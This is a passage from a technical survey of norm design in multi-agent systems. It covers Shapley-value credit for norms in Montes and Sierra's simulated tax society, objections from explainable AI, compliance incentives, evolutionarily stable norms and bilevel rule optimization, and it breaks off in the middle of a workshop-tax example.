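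Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members, called players. The players can be any elements, not only people, as long as every subset of them is assigned a number (*Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, 2024). Montes and Sierra treat norms as the players and alignment as the earnings.

### The general formula

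For a norm system with n norms, the Shapley value of norm i with respect to a value v is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × ( Algn(S ∪ {i}, v) - Algn(S, v) ).

The sum runs over every set S of norms that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of norms in S. The expression k! is the number of ways to order k items. The fraction in square brackets is therefore the share of all orderings of the norms in which exactly the norms in S come before i. With four norms, this share is 1/4 if S is empty or contains all three other norms, and 1/12 in every other case.

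Each of the other n - 1 norms is either in S or not, so the sum has 2^(n-1) terms. The tax society has four norms, so the sum for each norm has eight terms. The calculations for all four norms use the same 16 norm systems.

Most of these 16 systems lack at least one norm, but the simulation cannot run without a tax rate. Montes and Sierra therefore "remove" a norm by replacing its numbers with those from a baseline norm system that represents no regulation. Their baseline sets the tax rates, the catch rate and the fine to zero, and gives each wealth group 20% of the common fund, so nobody's wealth changes. They recommend choosing a baseline that leaves the initial state unchanged in every possible run, but have no systematic way to find one. The *Shapley calculator*, a software component from the VALAWAI project, which their institute coordinates, uses the same formula and kind of baseline.

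### What the values add up to

The Shapley values of all the norms add up to the alignment of the complete norm system minus the alignment of the baseline. To see why, take one order, such as taxes (T), redistribution (R), catching (C) and fining (F). The four contributions are:

- Algn(T) - Algn(baseline)
- Algn(T, R) - Algn(T)
- Algn(T, R, C) - Algn(T, R)
- Algn(T, R, C, F) - Algn(T, R, C)

For each order, the contributions add up to Algn(T, R, C, F) - Algn(baseline), because every intermediate alignment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. The average contributions therefore have the same total.

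Game theorists call this property efficiency. They usually assume that the empty group scores zero, but in the tax society the empty group is the baseline, which scores 0.34 on equality. The theory still applies because, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, subtracting the empty group's score from every score leaves all the contributions unchanged. The norms then share credit for the improvement over the baseline. Montes and Sierra considered looking for a baseline with an alignment of zero, which would make the contributions add up to the alignment itself, but they prefer the baseline without regulation because it is easier to interpret.

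The Shapley value also has three other properties:

- **Null norms:** a norm that never changes the alignment, whichever other norms are in force, has a value of zero.
- **Symmetry:** two norms that add the same amount to every combination of the other norms have equal values.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two scores, a norm's value for the total is the sum of its values for the parts.

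Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the credit has all four properties. Additivity is useful when a rule-maker combines values in a weighted sum. Suppose safety has a weight of 2/3 and convenience 1/3, and a speed limit has a Shapley value of 0.6 for safety and -0.3 for convenience. The speed limit's Shapley value for the combined score is 2/3 × 0.6 - 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.3. Montes and Sierra make little use of additivity because they combine equality and fairness by multiplying them.

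### Results for the tax society

Montes and Sierra calculated Shapley values for three of their norm systems, each with respect to the score that the search had maximized.

| | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Product norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribute | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catch | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of these values | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
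| Alignment minus baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Taxes get most of the credit for equality. For fairness, the other three norms have similar values, and Montes and Sierra conclude that directing money away from evaders matters about as much as catching and fining them. But norms that only work together would also have similar values. If none of the four had any effect without the other three, each would get 1.52 / 4 = 0.38, whatever its numbers were. The lower value of taxes for fairness makes sense, because if no evaders are caught, taxes help them. They pay nothing and still receive money from the fund.

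The first two columns add up correctly. This checks only the arithmetic, since the sum would match in any simulation, realistic or not. The third column falls short by 0.05, although Montes and Sierra report a sum of 0.88. Rounding four numbers can explain at most 0.02 of that. One of the listed values may be a misprint, or the Shapley values may come from fresh simulations in which the product norms scored about 0.61 instead of 0.66. The second explanation would fit the earlier suspicion that lucky runs inflated the 0.66.

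The equality norms score -0.28 on fairness. To find which norm holds that score down, a rule-maker could use the same 16 norm systems to compute the norms' Shapley values with respect to fairness.

### When a zero is misleading

Taxes have a Shapley value of 0.00 in the product norms, but abolishing them could still lower the score. Suppose that taxes alone lower the score by 0.4 because evaders get richer, catching evaders has no effect by itself, and the two together raise the score by 0.4. Taxes contribute -0.4 if they are added first and 0.4 if they are added second, so their Shapley value, which is the average, is zero. Abolishing them would still eliminate the whole gain.

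An average contribution of zero shows that a norm never affects alignment only if the norm system is monotone, meaning that adding a norm never lowers the alignment, whichever norms are already in force. Every contribution is then zero or positive, so the average can be zero only if each contribution is zero. Montes and Sierra tested for monotonicity by comparing each combination of norms with every combination that adds one norm to it. The equality norms were monotone, but the fairness and product norms were not.

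Taxes raise the score of the product norms. Without them, law-abiding agents would pay nothing, and equality would stay close to its initial 0.34. The product of the two grades can't be higher than the equality grade when both are positive, so the score would fall from 0.66 to about 0.34 or less. For their average contribution to be zero, taxes must lower the score in other combinations of norms, most likely those without catching. Part of that drop comes from the aggregation function, which gives a lower score for more equality when fairness is negative.

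In a monotone system, a small Shapley value also limits how much removing a norm can lower alignment. The norm's contribution to the complete system has a weight of 1/4 in its Shapley value, so it can be at most four times that value. Removing the fine from the equality norms would therefore lower alignment by at most 0.04, or 0.06 allowing for rounding. For catching, with a value of 0.07, the limit is about 0.3. Montes and Sierra describe every equality norm except taxes as null or close to it, which seems right for the fine but doesn't follow for catching.

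The test for monotonicity is sensitive to noise. In the tax society, catching alone changes nothing, so its true alignment equals the baseline's. If the two estimates came from separate random runs, about half of these comparisons would show a decrease. Using the same starting wealth in both sets of runs avoids this problem.

### How the baseline affects the credit

Under Montes and Sierra's baseline, the common fund is always empty, so it doesn't matter how the norms would split it. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would also leave the society unchanged. Their criterion allows both baselines, but the two give very different Shapley values.

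In one example round of the equality norms, there are no evaders, and taxes and redistribution are the only players. The round lowers the Gini index between the five groups' average wealth from 0.32 to 0.21, which raises the equality grade by 0.22.

| Split of the fund in the baseline | Gini index with the taxes and this split | Shapley value of taxes | Shapley value of redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
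| 20% for each group | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Everything for the richest group | 0.46 | -0.03 | 0.25 |

Taxes get nearly all the credit with the first baseline and slightly negative credit with the second, although the norms and their combined effect are the same.

This changes the meaning of the 0.03 for redistribution in the full results. In the round above, collecting the taxes lowers the Gini index only from 0.320 to 0.315, because every group gives up a broadly similar share of its wealth. Paying out the fund then lowers it to 0.208. Montes and Sierra infer instead that inequality falls mainly when the taxes are collected. Redistribution scores only 0.03 because the baseline already shares the fund equally, and the optimized split is hardly better. A society that stopped sharing the fund would lose most of its gain in equality.

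Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same kind of dependence in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's prediction. The players are the input features, such as an applicant's age and income, and different ways of removing a feature give very different results. The proof that the Shapley value is unique therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right. One of the methods, Baseline Shapley, replaces a missing feature with its value in a chosen baseline, just as Montes and Sierra do with norms.

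Sundararajan and Najmi think it is useful to be able to choose the baseline. If a bank has rejected a loan application, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age no credit or blame, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. A council could likewise use its current rules as the baseline. The Shapley values would then measure how much each proposed change contributes, which is probably what the council wants to know. If no baseline stands out, one can average the results over several.

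### Objections from explainable AI

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the best-known method for explaining predictions with Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that such methods are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Several of its objections also apply to norms.

An average can hide how the norms interact. In the two-norm example, catching and fining depend on each other, and their values are 0.6 and 0.4. The values would be the same if catching always added 0.6 and fining always added 0.4, regardless of the other norm. But dropping the fine would then lower alignment by 0.4, compared with 0.8 in the original example. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging over all possible comparisons is a sensible summary, because people usually care about particular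 ones. A council thinking of abolishing a fine should compare the complete norm system with and without it. For a system of four norms, a rule-maker could publish the alignment of all 16 combinations.

The values also depend on what counts as a separate player. Suppose the town catches evaders by audits and by tip-offs, and either method alone works as well as both together. If audits and tip-offs count as two norms, each gets 0.23 and the value of fining rises from 0.4 to 0.53, although the society behaves as before. Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect for duplicate features. Montes and Sierra let the designer decide how to divide the regulations into norms, and they treat the five tax rates as a single norm. Treating each rate as a separate norm could also change the values of catching and fining.

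A positive Shapley value doesn't show that a stricter norm would be better. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 2 - (x - 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When x = 1, the Shapley value of x is 2, but any change to x would lower the output. Similarly, the 0.50 for taxes doesn't mean that higher rates would increase equality.

Another objection concerns additivity. Kumar and colleagues question this requirement because the sum of two games has little natural meaning. Without it, though, other ways of dividing the credit satisfy the remaining axioms. A good reply is that the Shapley value can be derived from consistency instead. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) does this using a theorem by H. Peyton Young. Roughly, consistency means that a player whose contributions are at least as large in one game as in another cannot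 get less credit in the first. This seems reasonable for norms, since a fine that does more good in every combination should not get less credit.

Symmetry is also open to challenge, because some orders make more sense than others. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige drop symmetry to account for causal structure, for example by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If catching must come before fining, only one order remains in the two-norm example, and the values become 0.2 for catching and 0.8 for fining. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on what the analyst already believes about the causes.

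Other critics compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it is in at least one minimal set of conditions that explains the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

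Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, reply that these flaws are no reason to abandon Shapley values, and propose a new definition of the scores that avoids them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise traces the errors to the characteristic function, which assigns a number to each set of players. For norms, this function is the alignment of each combination, including the numbers from the baseline. A better baseline can therefore correct some misleading values, such as the low credit for redistribution, but helpful and harmful contributions can still cancel whenever the system is not monotone.

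Researchers still disagree about how to define the characteristic function for predictions. *Verified SHAP* (2026) treats this as a central question, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the literature contains several versions. Both papers use a version that replaces missing features with values drawn from data, which amounts to averaging over many baselines. The original developers of SHAP favour this version because it has a causal interpretation.

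Kumar and colleagues also criticize this version because the replacement can create unrealistic inputs, such as a height that doesn't fit the weight, and a model's output for these may be meaningless. This is less of a problem for norms, because a simulator has explicit rules for every combination. It can calculate, for example, what happens when a society has fines but never catches anyone. Such combinations still affect the average, even if no rule-maker would consider adopting them.

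### Noise and long lists of norms

Simulation only estimates each alignment, so small differences between Shapley values may be noise. Without norms, the fairness grade has a standard deviation of about 0.25 between runs, so an average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.011. A Shapley value combines 16 such averages, and its standard error is about 0.006 if grades vary as much under the other norm systems. The difference between 0.45 for redistribution and 0.46 for catching is therefore within the expected error. The 2021 paper by Montes and Sierra gives 0.41 instead of 0.42 for the fine, which is also within the expected error. Equality grades vary much less between runs, so noise matters less for them.

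The number of possible norm systems doubles with each additional norm. Twenty norms have 1,048,576 combinations, and simulating each one 500 times would take more than 524 million runs. The usual solution is to draw orders at random, add the norms one at a time in each order, and average each norm's contribution across the orders. A sample of 1,000 orders requires computing about 19,000 alignments. If a norm's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, plus any noise from the simulations. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

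### Power indices for agents

The same mathematics can measure how much a norm system depends on each agent's compliance. *Power in Normative Systems* (Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek, Moshe Tennenholtz and Michael Wooldridge, 2009) does this with power indices from the study of voting. A voter's Banzhaf index is the share of all combinations of the other voters that lose without that voter but win with them. In a norm system, the agents take the place of the voters, and a group "wins" if the norms achieve their goal when only that group complies.

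Suppose a warehouse corridor stays clear if robot A and at least one of robots B and C obey the traffic rules. B and C can each comply or not, which gives four combinations. A's compliance makes the difference in three of them, so A has a Banzhaf index of 3/4. B's compliance matters only if A complies and C does not, so B has an index of 1/4, as does C. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Unlike the Shapley values, the Banzhaf indices don't have to add up to 1.

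Ågotnes and his co-authors suggest that designers should usually spread this power evenly to avoid a single point of failure. They also proved that calculating the indices is #P-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *Scientia Potentia Est*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2011) later used power indices to measure how important each agent is to what a group knows.

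In the warehouse, the designer could reduce the dependence on A by changing the layout so that any two robots that follow the rules are enough to keep the corridor clear. Each robot would then have a Banzhaf index of 1/2, and the corridor would stay clear even if one of the three broke the rules.

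## Will self-interested agents obey the chosen norms?

Agents in the tax society don't decide whether to pay. Montes and Sierra left such decisions out to keep the example simple, and their method would also work if the simulated agents made them. But a real taxpayer, or a program that works for its owner, may compare what it would lose by obeying a norm with its expected loss from violating it.

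### When evasion pays

Suppose stopping at the school gate is worth 8 euros to a driver. The fine is 60 euros, and the warden catches one violation in ten. Stopping then costs 6 euros on average, so the driver stops. If the warden caught one violation in five, stopping would cost 12 euros on average, and the driver would park elsewhere. A risk-neutral agent, meaning one that cares only about averages, obeys when

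probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the violation.

Economists have modelled tax evasion as a gamble of this kind since the 1970s. In the tax society, let t be the tax rate, p the catch rate and f the fine. A caught evader pays the tax plus the fine, up to its entire wealth. If the fine is a share of the evader's wealth, paying the tax costs no more than evading it when

p × min(1, t + f) ≥ t.

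The table gives the tax and an evader's expected payment, both as a percentage of wealth, under three of the norm systems that Montes and Sierra found.

| Wealth group | Equality norms: tax, evader's payment | Fairness norms: tax, evader's payment | Product norms: tax, evader's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poorest) | 20, 36 | 1, 26 | 2, 24 |
| 2 | 29, 40 | 30, 39 | 79, 31 |
| 3 | 26, 38 | 37, 42 | 56, 31 |
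| 4 | 35, 42 | 72, 45 | 65, 31 |
| 5 (richest) | 27, 39 | 66, 45 | 59, 31 |

Under the equality norms, evasion isn't profitable for any group. Under the fairness norms it is profitable for the two richest groups, and under the product norms for every group except the poorest. A higher fine would not help in these cases, because evaders can't lose more than everything they own. Their expected payment, as a share of their wealth, therefore can't exceed the catch rate. Any tax rate above the catch rate makes evasion profitable, and the catch rate can't exceed 50%.

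The answer changes if the fine is a share of the unpaid tax. A caught evader then pays (1 + f) × t, the tax rate cancels out, and the condition becomes

p × (1 + f) ≥ 1.

The left side is 0.71 for the equality norms, 0.70 for the fairness norms and 0.55 for the product norms, so every agent is better off evading under all three. The cap on payments further increases the incentive to evade. Even the highest catch rate (50%) and fine (100%) that the search allows would only make agents indifferent between paying and evading.

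Montes and Sierra don't specify whether the fine is a share of a caught evader's wealth or of the unpaid tax, but their Shapley values suggest the unpaid tax. If the fine were 56% of wealth, catching and fining evaders would work without any taxes. In ten steps, it would push about 98% of evaders into the poorest group and raise the fairness score from -0.59 to about 0.95. Half of the weighted comparisons between catching and taxes involve combinations that include the fine, and taxes without catching only help evaders. The Shapley value of catching would therefore have to exceed that of taxes by at least half of the gain in fairness, or about 0.77. The reported values are 0.46 and 0.19, a difference of only 0.27. A fine on the unpaid tax fits these values better, because catching and fining then achieve nothing without taxes.

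If all 200 agents evaded, the fairness score would be -0.6 under any norms, because a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth. Equality would decline less. A rough calculation with a 27% tax rate for everyone, and the catch rate and fine from the equality norms, gives a Gini index of about 0.22 after ten steps. The equality alignment would then be about 0.56, compared with 0.95 when only ten agents evade and 0.34 without norms.

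These calculations cover one step at a time, but agents who look further ahead might pay to avoid getting stuck in the poorest group, which receives only 2% of the fund under the fairness norms. Risk-averse agents would also pay more often than the inequality predicts. People also have other reasons for paying. In *RAND's Interdisciplinary Behavioral and Social Science Agent-Based Model of Income Tax Evasion* (Vardavas, Katkar and colleagues, 2019), compliance depends on people's past experience of audits and penalties, how fair they think the tax rates are and the people they know. In a model like this, a tax that people consider unfair can reduce compliance even if the catch rate and the fine stay the same.

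A rule-maker could add the compliance inequality to the search as a constraint for each group. The simulation could instead include agents that learn how to respond to the rules, but this makes the search harder.

### Norms as the rules of a game

The compliance inequality treats the gain from a violation as fixed, but that gain often depends on what other agents do. For example, keeping to the right is safe for a robot only if the other robots do the same. The stable social laws that Tennenholtz proposed in 1998 account for this, and later work extends the idea to agents with more complicated goals.

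In *Normative System Games* (2007), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge model a system as a network of states and transitions, and a norm system as a set of forbidden transitions. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, such as "never collide" and, ranked higher, "never collide and always reach the next station". Each agent chooses whether to comply, and its payoff is the rank of the best goal the resulting behaviour satisfies. A norm system is a Nash implementation if full compliance is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by being the only one to violate the norms.

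Deciding whether a Nash implementation exists is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law for robots that always obey. Requiring obedience to be rational therefore does not put the problem in a harder complexity class, but in practice it can rule out the norms the rule-maker would like best.

Full compliance may be only one of several equilibria. If every robot keeps to the left despite the law, no robot gains by being the first to obey. Bulling and Dastani (2016) study this kind of problem in *Norm-Based Mechanism Design*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired result. In their version, the rule-maker chooses norms and sanctions without necessarily knowing the agents' preferences. The norms implement the desired behaviour if the agents' equilibrium strategies produce it for every combination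 of preferences considered.

Bulling and Dastani place the problems of checking and finding such norms in the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, where problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. A typical second-level problem is to decide whether some choice satisfies an easily checked condition for every possible reply. For example, a rule-maker may ask whether some set of fines makes some desired behaviour stable against every deviation. Asking whether some set of fines makes every equilibrium desirable adds another alternation between "some" and "every", which is typical of the third level. A guarantee about every equilibrium is more useful to a rule-maker who can't tell agents which one to play.

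Some games have no equilibrium. In *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, Perelli (2019) introduces norms that restrict the agents until one exists, and shows that suitable restrictions can always be found. Two other versions of the problem account for the cost of implementing the norms. Perelli's procedures take doubly to triply exponential time. Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, so these methods are practical only for very small systems. Perelli notes that checking for equilibria without norms is already this hard.

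Restrictions can also depend on what has happened before. A council might ban a driver from the school street for a week after a second violation. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues represent such norms as small machines that change state as events occur. The rule-maker states an objective in a logic that can express what groups of agents can bring about, and the task is to create or revise norms that meet it.

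### Equilibrium in values instead of payoffs

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, replace payoffs with alignment scores. Each agent i has a value and a strategy e(i), which tells it how to act throughout the game. An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can raise its own alignment by changing strategy alone:

Algn_i(all agents keep their strategies) ≥ Algn_i(only agent i switches), for every agent i and every other strategy it could use.

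A set of strategies leads to a Pareto optimal alignment if no other set would give one agent a higher alignment without lowering another's.

Montes and Sierra illustrate these definitions with ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs for agents A and B in each round are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Defecting earns an agent 3 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. If both defect, they get 3 each instead of the 6 each they would get by cooperating.

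The agents can care about personal gain or equality. For personal gain, payoffs of 0, 3, 6 and 9 have grades of -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1. For equality, the grade after each round is 1 - 2 × (difference in accumulated wealth) / (total wealth). The alignment is the average grade over the ten rounds, estimated from 10,000 simulated games for each pair of strategies.

In the first experiment, each agent cooperates at random with a fixed probability. If both agents care about personal gain, the only equilibrium is that neither ever cooperates. The result is the same if one cares about gain and the other about equality, because the first always defects and the second also defects to keep outcomes equal. Neither outcome is Pareto optimal.

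Montes and Sierra report that if both agents care about equality, there are infinitely many equilibria, one for every probability of cooperating that the agents could share. A shared probability is an equilibrium if both agents always cooperate or always defect, but not in general. Suppose that both cooperate 90% of the time. Although their probabilities match, they choose different actions in 18% of rounds, and A's alignment is about 0.78. If A switched to always cooperating, their actions would differ in only 10% of rounds, and A's alignment would rise to about 0.83.

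In the second experiment, B still cooperates with a fixed probability, but A reacts to the previous round. A flips a coin in the first round and then follows one of three strategies:

- **Tit-for-tat:** do what B did in the previous round.
- **Mostly cooperate:** defect only if both agents defected in the previous round.
- **Mostly defect:** cooperate only if both agents cooperated in the previous round.

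The table shows the reported equilibria alongside those that follow from the payoffs and the definition.

| A's value, B's value | Reported equilibria | Recalculated equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, equality | tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; B always cooperates | the same, and mostly defect with B never cooperating |
| Gain, gain | tit-for-tat or mostly defect; B never cooperates | mostly defect; B never cooperates |
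| Gain, equality | tit-for-tat or mostly defect; B never cooperates | mostly defect; B never cooperates |
| Equality, gain | tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; B always cooperates | tit-for-tat with B always cooperating, and mostly defect with B never cooperating |

The second row excludes tit-for-tat because B would not keep defecting against it. After the first round, B earns an average of 3 + 3q per round if it cooperates with probability q, so it does best by always cooperating. Montes and Sierra observe that B's alignment also rises as it cooperates more in this case.

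They conclude that giving A these strategies shifts the equilibrium for equality towards cooperation. The recalculation supports the weaker conclusion that cooperation is an equilibrium when A cares about equality, but so is defection in nearly every round. When both agents care about equality, the cooperative equilibrium gives them an alignment of about 0.74 and the other about 0.65, and the definition does not specify which one they should play.

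An alignment equilibrium doesn't generally show that self-interested agents will obey the norms. If two agents care only about equality, always cooperating is an equilibrium in alignment scores, but each could earn 3 more per round by defecting. Equilibria in alignment scores and in payoffs coincide when the value is personal gain, because its grade is 2/9 of the payoff, minus 1. For any other value, the concept predicts behaviour only if the agents pursue that value. It may suit software designed to promote equality, but it is little help in predicting whether a tax evader will start paying.

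No norms were in force in either experiment, and Montes and Sierra leave the effect of taxes, fines and bans to future work. Given the payoffs, an expected fine of more than 3 for each defection would make cooperation the better choice for agents who care about their gain after fines. Agents who care only about equality could still defect together, since both would pay the same fines.

Montes and Sierra also leave open when an alignment equilibrium exists. For games like this one, Nash's theorem gives part of the answer. If the number of rounds and the available actions are finite, and agents can randomize over all strategies for the whole game, alignment is an expected payoff in a finite game, so an equilibrium exists. This guarantee no longer holds if agents can use only a restricted set of strategies, as in the two experiments.

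### Letting norms compete

Another way to find norms that agents will follow is to let the agents try several and see which ones spread. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, do this while the system is running:

1. Watch for conflicts, such as collisions between cars, and record the situation just before each one as a game.
2. Create a norm for each combination of roles that could be forbidden to go, and give each norm to an equal share of the agents.
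3. Record how well agents do with each norm, and give recent results more weight.
4. Increase the share of agents that use norms with above-average fitness, and reduce the share that use the others.

Step 4 uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

new share = F + F × (f - average fitness).

F is a norm's current share of the agents and f is its fitness, which depends on how well the agents who follow it do. The equation can represent agents who imitate whatever seems to work for others.

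In one example, two cars meet at a junction, one on the left and one on the right. A car gets 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely. Half of the cars never give way, and the other half give way to the right, so they stop only when they are on the left. A pair avoids a collision only if the car on the left gives way.

Each combination of norms has a probability of 0.25. Never giving way earns 1 in one of the four combinations, when the car is on the right and the other car stops, so its fitness is 0.25. Giving way to the right earns 0.7 in both combinations where the car is on the left and 1 in one where it is on the right, so its fitness is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.7 + 1) = 0.6. The average fitness is 0.425. The share of cars that give way therefore rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 - 0.425) = 0.5875, and the share that never give way falls to 0.4125.

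A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no one can do better with an alternative. Giving way to the right is stable in this sense. When all cars follow it, a car on the left that drives on gets a payoff of 0 instead of 0.7, and a car on the right that stops gets 0.7 instead of 1. An evolutionarily stable norm system has one such norm for every game the agents play.

Morales and colleagues tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with two crossing roads, where each car sees only the four cells around its front. In 1,000 simulations, the cars settled on a norm system after an average of 54 rounds, each lasting 200 time steps. The method identified 64 games of four types.

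| Type of game | Number | Norms that the cars adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cars should give way | 12 | give way to the right (49%) or to the left (51%) |
| Both cars must stop, for example because of a wreck | 7 | always give way (100%) |
| A car can keep its distance from the car ahead | 40 | stop (90%) or go (10%) |
| A car is stuck in a traffic jam | 5 | stop (100%) |

The paper's table swaps the two percentages for keeping a distance, but a later experiment agrees with the text. Some cars adopt "go" because the car ahead doesn't always stop. Going earns an average of 1 minus the risk of a collision, which is more than the 0.7 for stopping whenever the risk is below 30%.

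The near-even split between right and left shows that several norm systems can be stable in the same society. The agents' early experiences determine which one they adopt. A rule-maker who prefers one, perhaps because it suits the roads outside the simulation, could start more of the cars with that norm.

### Stable norms can be bad norms

Morales and colleagues then varied the reward for stopping from 0 to 1, which changes how the cars weigh delays against collisions. With a reward of 0, the cars ended up never giving way, and the norms prevented no collisions. With rewards of 0.1 to 0.3, the norms prevented up to 80% of collisions, and with 0.7 or 0.8, up to 93%. With a reward of 1, there were no collisions because every car stopped and stayed where it was, so that norm system would get a perfect score if judged only on safety.

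The method finds norms that suit the agents, regardless of what the rule-maker wants. Morales and colleagues say it cannot produce norms for a global goal that conflicts with the agents' own goals, and they plan to add sanctions for such cases. They suggest using the current version to predict which norms a population will accept. These predictions could be a useful check on an optimized norm system if the simulated agents have realistic preferences.

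Their fitness formula also favours norms that are already common. In standard evolutionary game theory, a strategy's fitness is the average payoff to those who use it. Their formula multiplies this payoff by the norm's share of the population. In the junction example, giving way to the right always earns more than never giving way, but under their formula it spreads only if more than 15% of cars already use it. At a share of 10%, its fitness is 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.08, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for never giving way.

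This affects the test of stability. Morales and colleagues started 100 simulations with every car following a norm system from the first experiment, and added cars with random alternative norms in each of 400 rounds. The original system won every time. But under their formula, a rare norm has low fitness even if its users do very well, so an established norm system would pass the test easily. The direct comparison of payoffs is better evidence that giving way to one side is stable. The formula may also explain some of the failures at low rewards, since a car that stops for a reward of 0.1 still does better than one that crashes.

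### Revising sanctions during operation

When the agents' interests conflict with the rule-maker's, the rule-maker needs sanctions but may not know in advance how large they should be. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) presents a method for adjusting them while the system runs. The method learns a Bayesian network from records of the system's behaviour. This network models how the probabilities of events depend on each other, and is used to estimate how likely the system is to meet its objectives when agents obey or violate each norm. The method combines this with an estimate of the agents' preferences to decide which sanctions to change. In a traffic simulator, it quickly identified the best revisions of the initial norms.

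The council could use the same two kinds of information. Suppose 95% of days pass without a near-miss when drivers respect the no-stopping zone, but only 80% do when they don't. This suggests that obedience helps prevent near-misses. If most drivers value a stop at no more than 8 euros and the warden catches one violation in five, a fine of just over 40 euros should deter them. If the two percentages were equal, the council would have little reason to raise the fine and might ask whether it needs the zone.

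Such records can mislead if something else affects both obedience and safety. On rainy days, more parents may stop at the gate and drivers may see less, so near-misses would rise with violations even if the zone had no effect. The council could reduce this problem by comparing rainy days only with other rainy days, or by changing the fine in randomly chosen weeks.

Revising sanctions also does not settle whether people should obey the norm. A large enough fine can make people follow a norm that serves none of their values, as long as the authority can detect violations and collect the money.

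### Equilibrium between norms and values

Ajmeri and colleagues propose value-norm equilibrium as a broader goal for systems of people and the software agents that act for them. Such a system is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can act on their values while following the norms. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this can hold even when a member would gain by violating a norm. A system can function well when it is only close to equilibrium, and some disobedience may be desirable.

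Ajmeri and colleagues argue that a system may be out of equilibrium because its members have different priorities, because they don't know their priorities until they have to act on them, or because the norms don't reflect everyone's values. Their examples of misalignment include a mask mandate that most passengers ignore and a vaccination rule that remains in force after the pandemic ends. They see repeated violations and complaints as possible evidence that a norm needs revision, whereas a single violation may be noise.

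The system can approach equilibrium if the organization revises its norms or if members reconsider their values, which Ajmeri and colleagues call value reflection. They argue that without reflection, an organization might keep adjusting its norms to passing demands. But a measure of alignment between norms and values rises just as much when people adapt to a bad norm as when the organization repeals it. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be transparent and to preserve autonomy and pluralism, and they propose that agents consult the people they represent when necessary. An optimizer would need these conditions as constraints, because the alignment score doesn't include them.

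Ajmeri and colleagues also ask how quickly norms and values can change together. People stop trusting norms that change too slowly, and they can't coordinate when norms change too fast. A gradual drift in values may at some point lead to mass violation of an outdated norm, while a successful norm may permanently change what people value. Ajmeri and colleagues call for simulations and mathematical models to estimate where these tipping points lie.

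The proposal is a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiment. Its most practical recommendation is to develop measures that distinguish people who obey out of conviction from those who obey out of fear. Two school streets may both have 95% compliance, but if drivers on one obey only because of a camera, violations there will rise when the camera breaks.

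## How are rules optimized against agents who adapt to them?

Every new fine or tax rate changes what self-interested agents do. A rule-maker who searches for the best norm system therefore has to predict how the agents will respond to each candidate. This is a bilevel problem, in which the rule-maker's optimization problem contains those of the agents:

N\* = arg max W(N, y), subject to y being in Eq(N).

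W(N, y) is the rule-maker's score, such as a measure of alignment, when the rules are N and the agents use the strategies y = (y₁, ..., y_k). Eq(N) is the set of Nash equilibria of the game that the rules create. In *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026) call the agents followers and the rule-maker the leader, because it commits first. Games with this order of moves are called Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied them in 1934.

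### A tax on a noisy workshop

Suppose a workshop gains 10x - x²/2 from running its machines for x hours a day, and each hour harms the neighbours by 4. An extra hour is worth 10 - x to the workshop, so without a tax it runs the machines for 10 hours. It gains 50, the neighbours lose 40, and welfare is 10.

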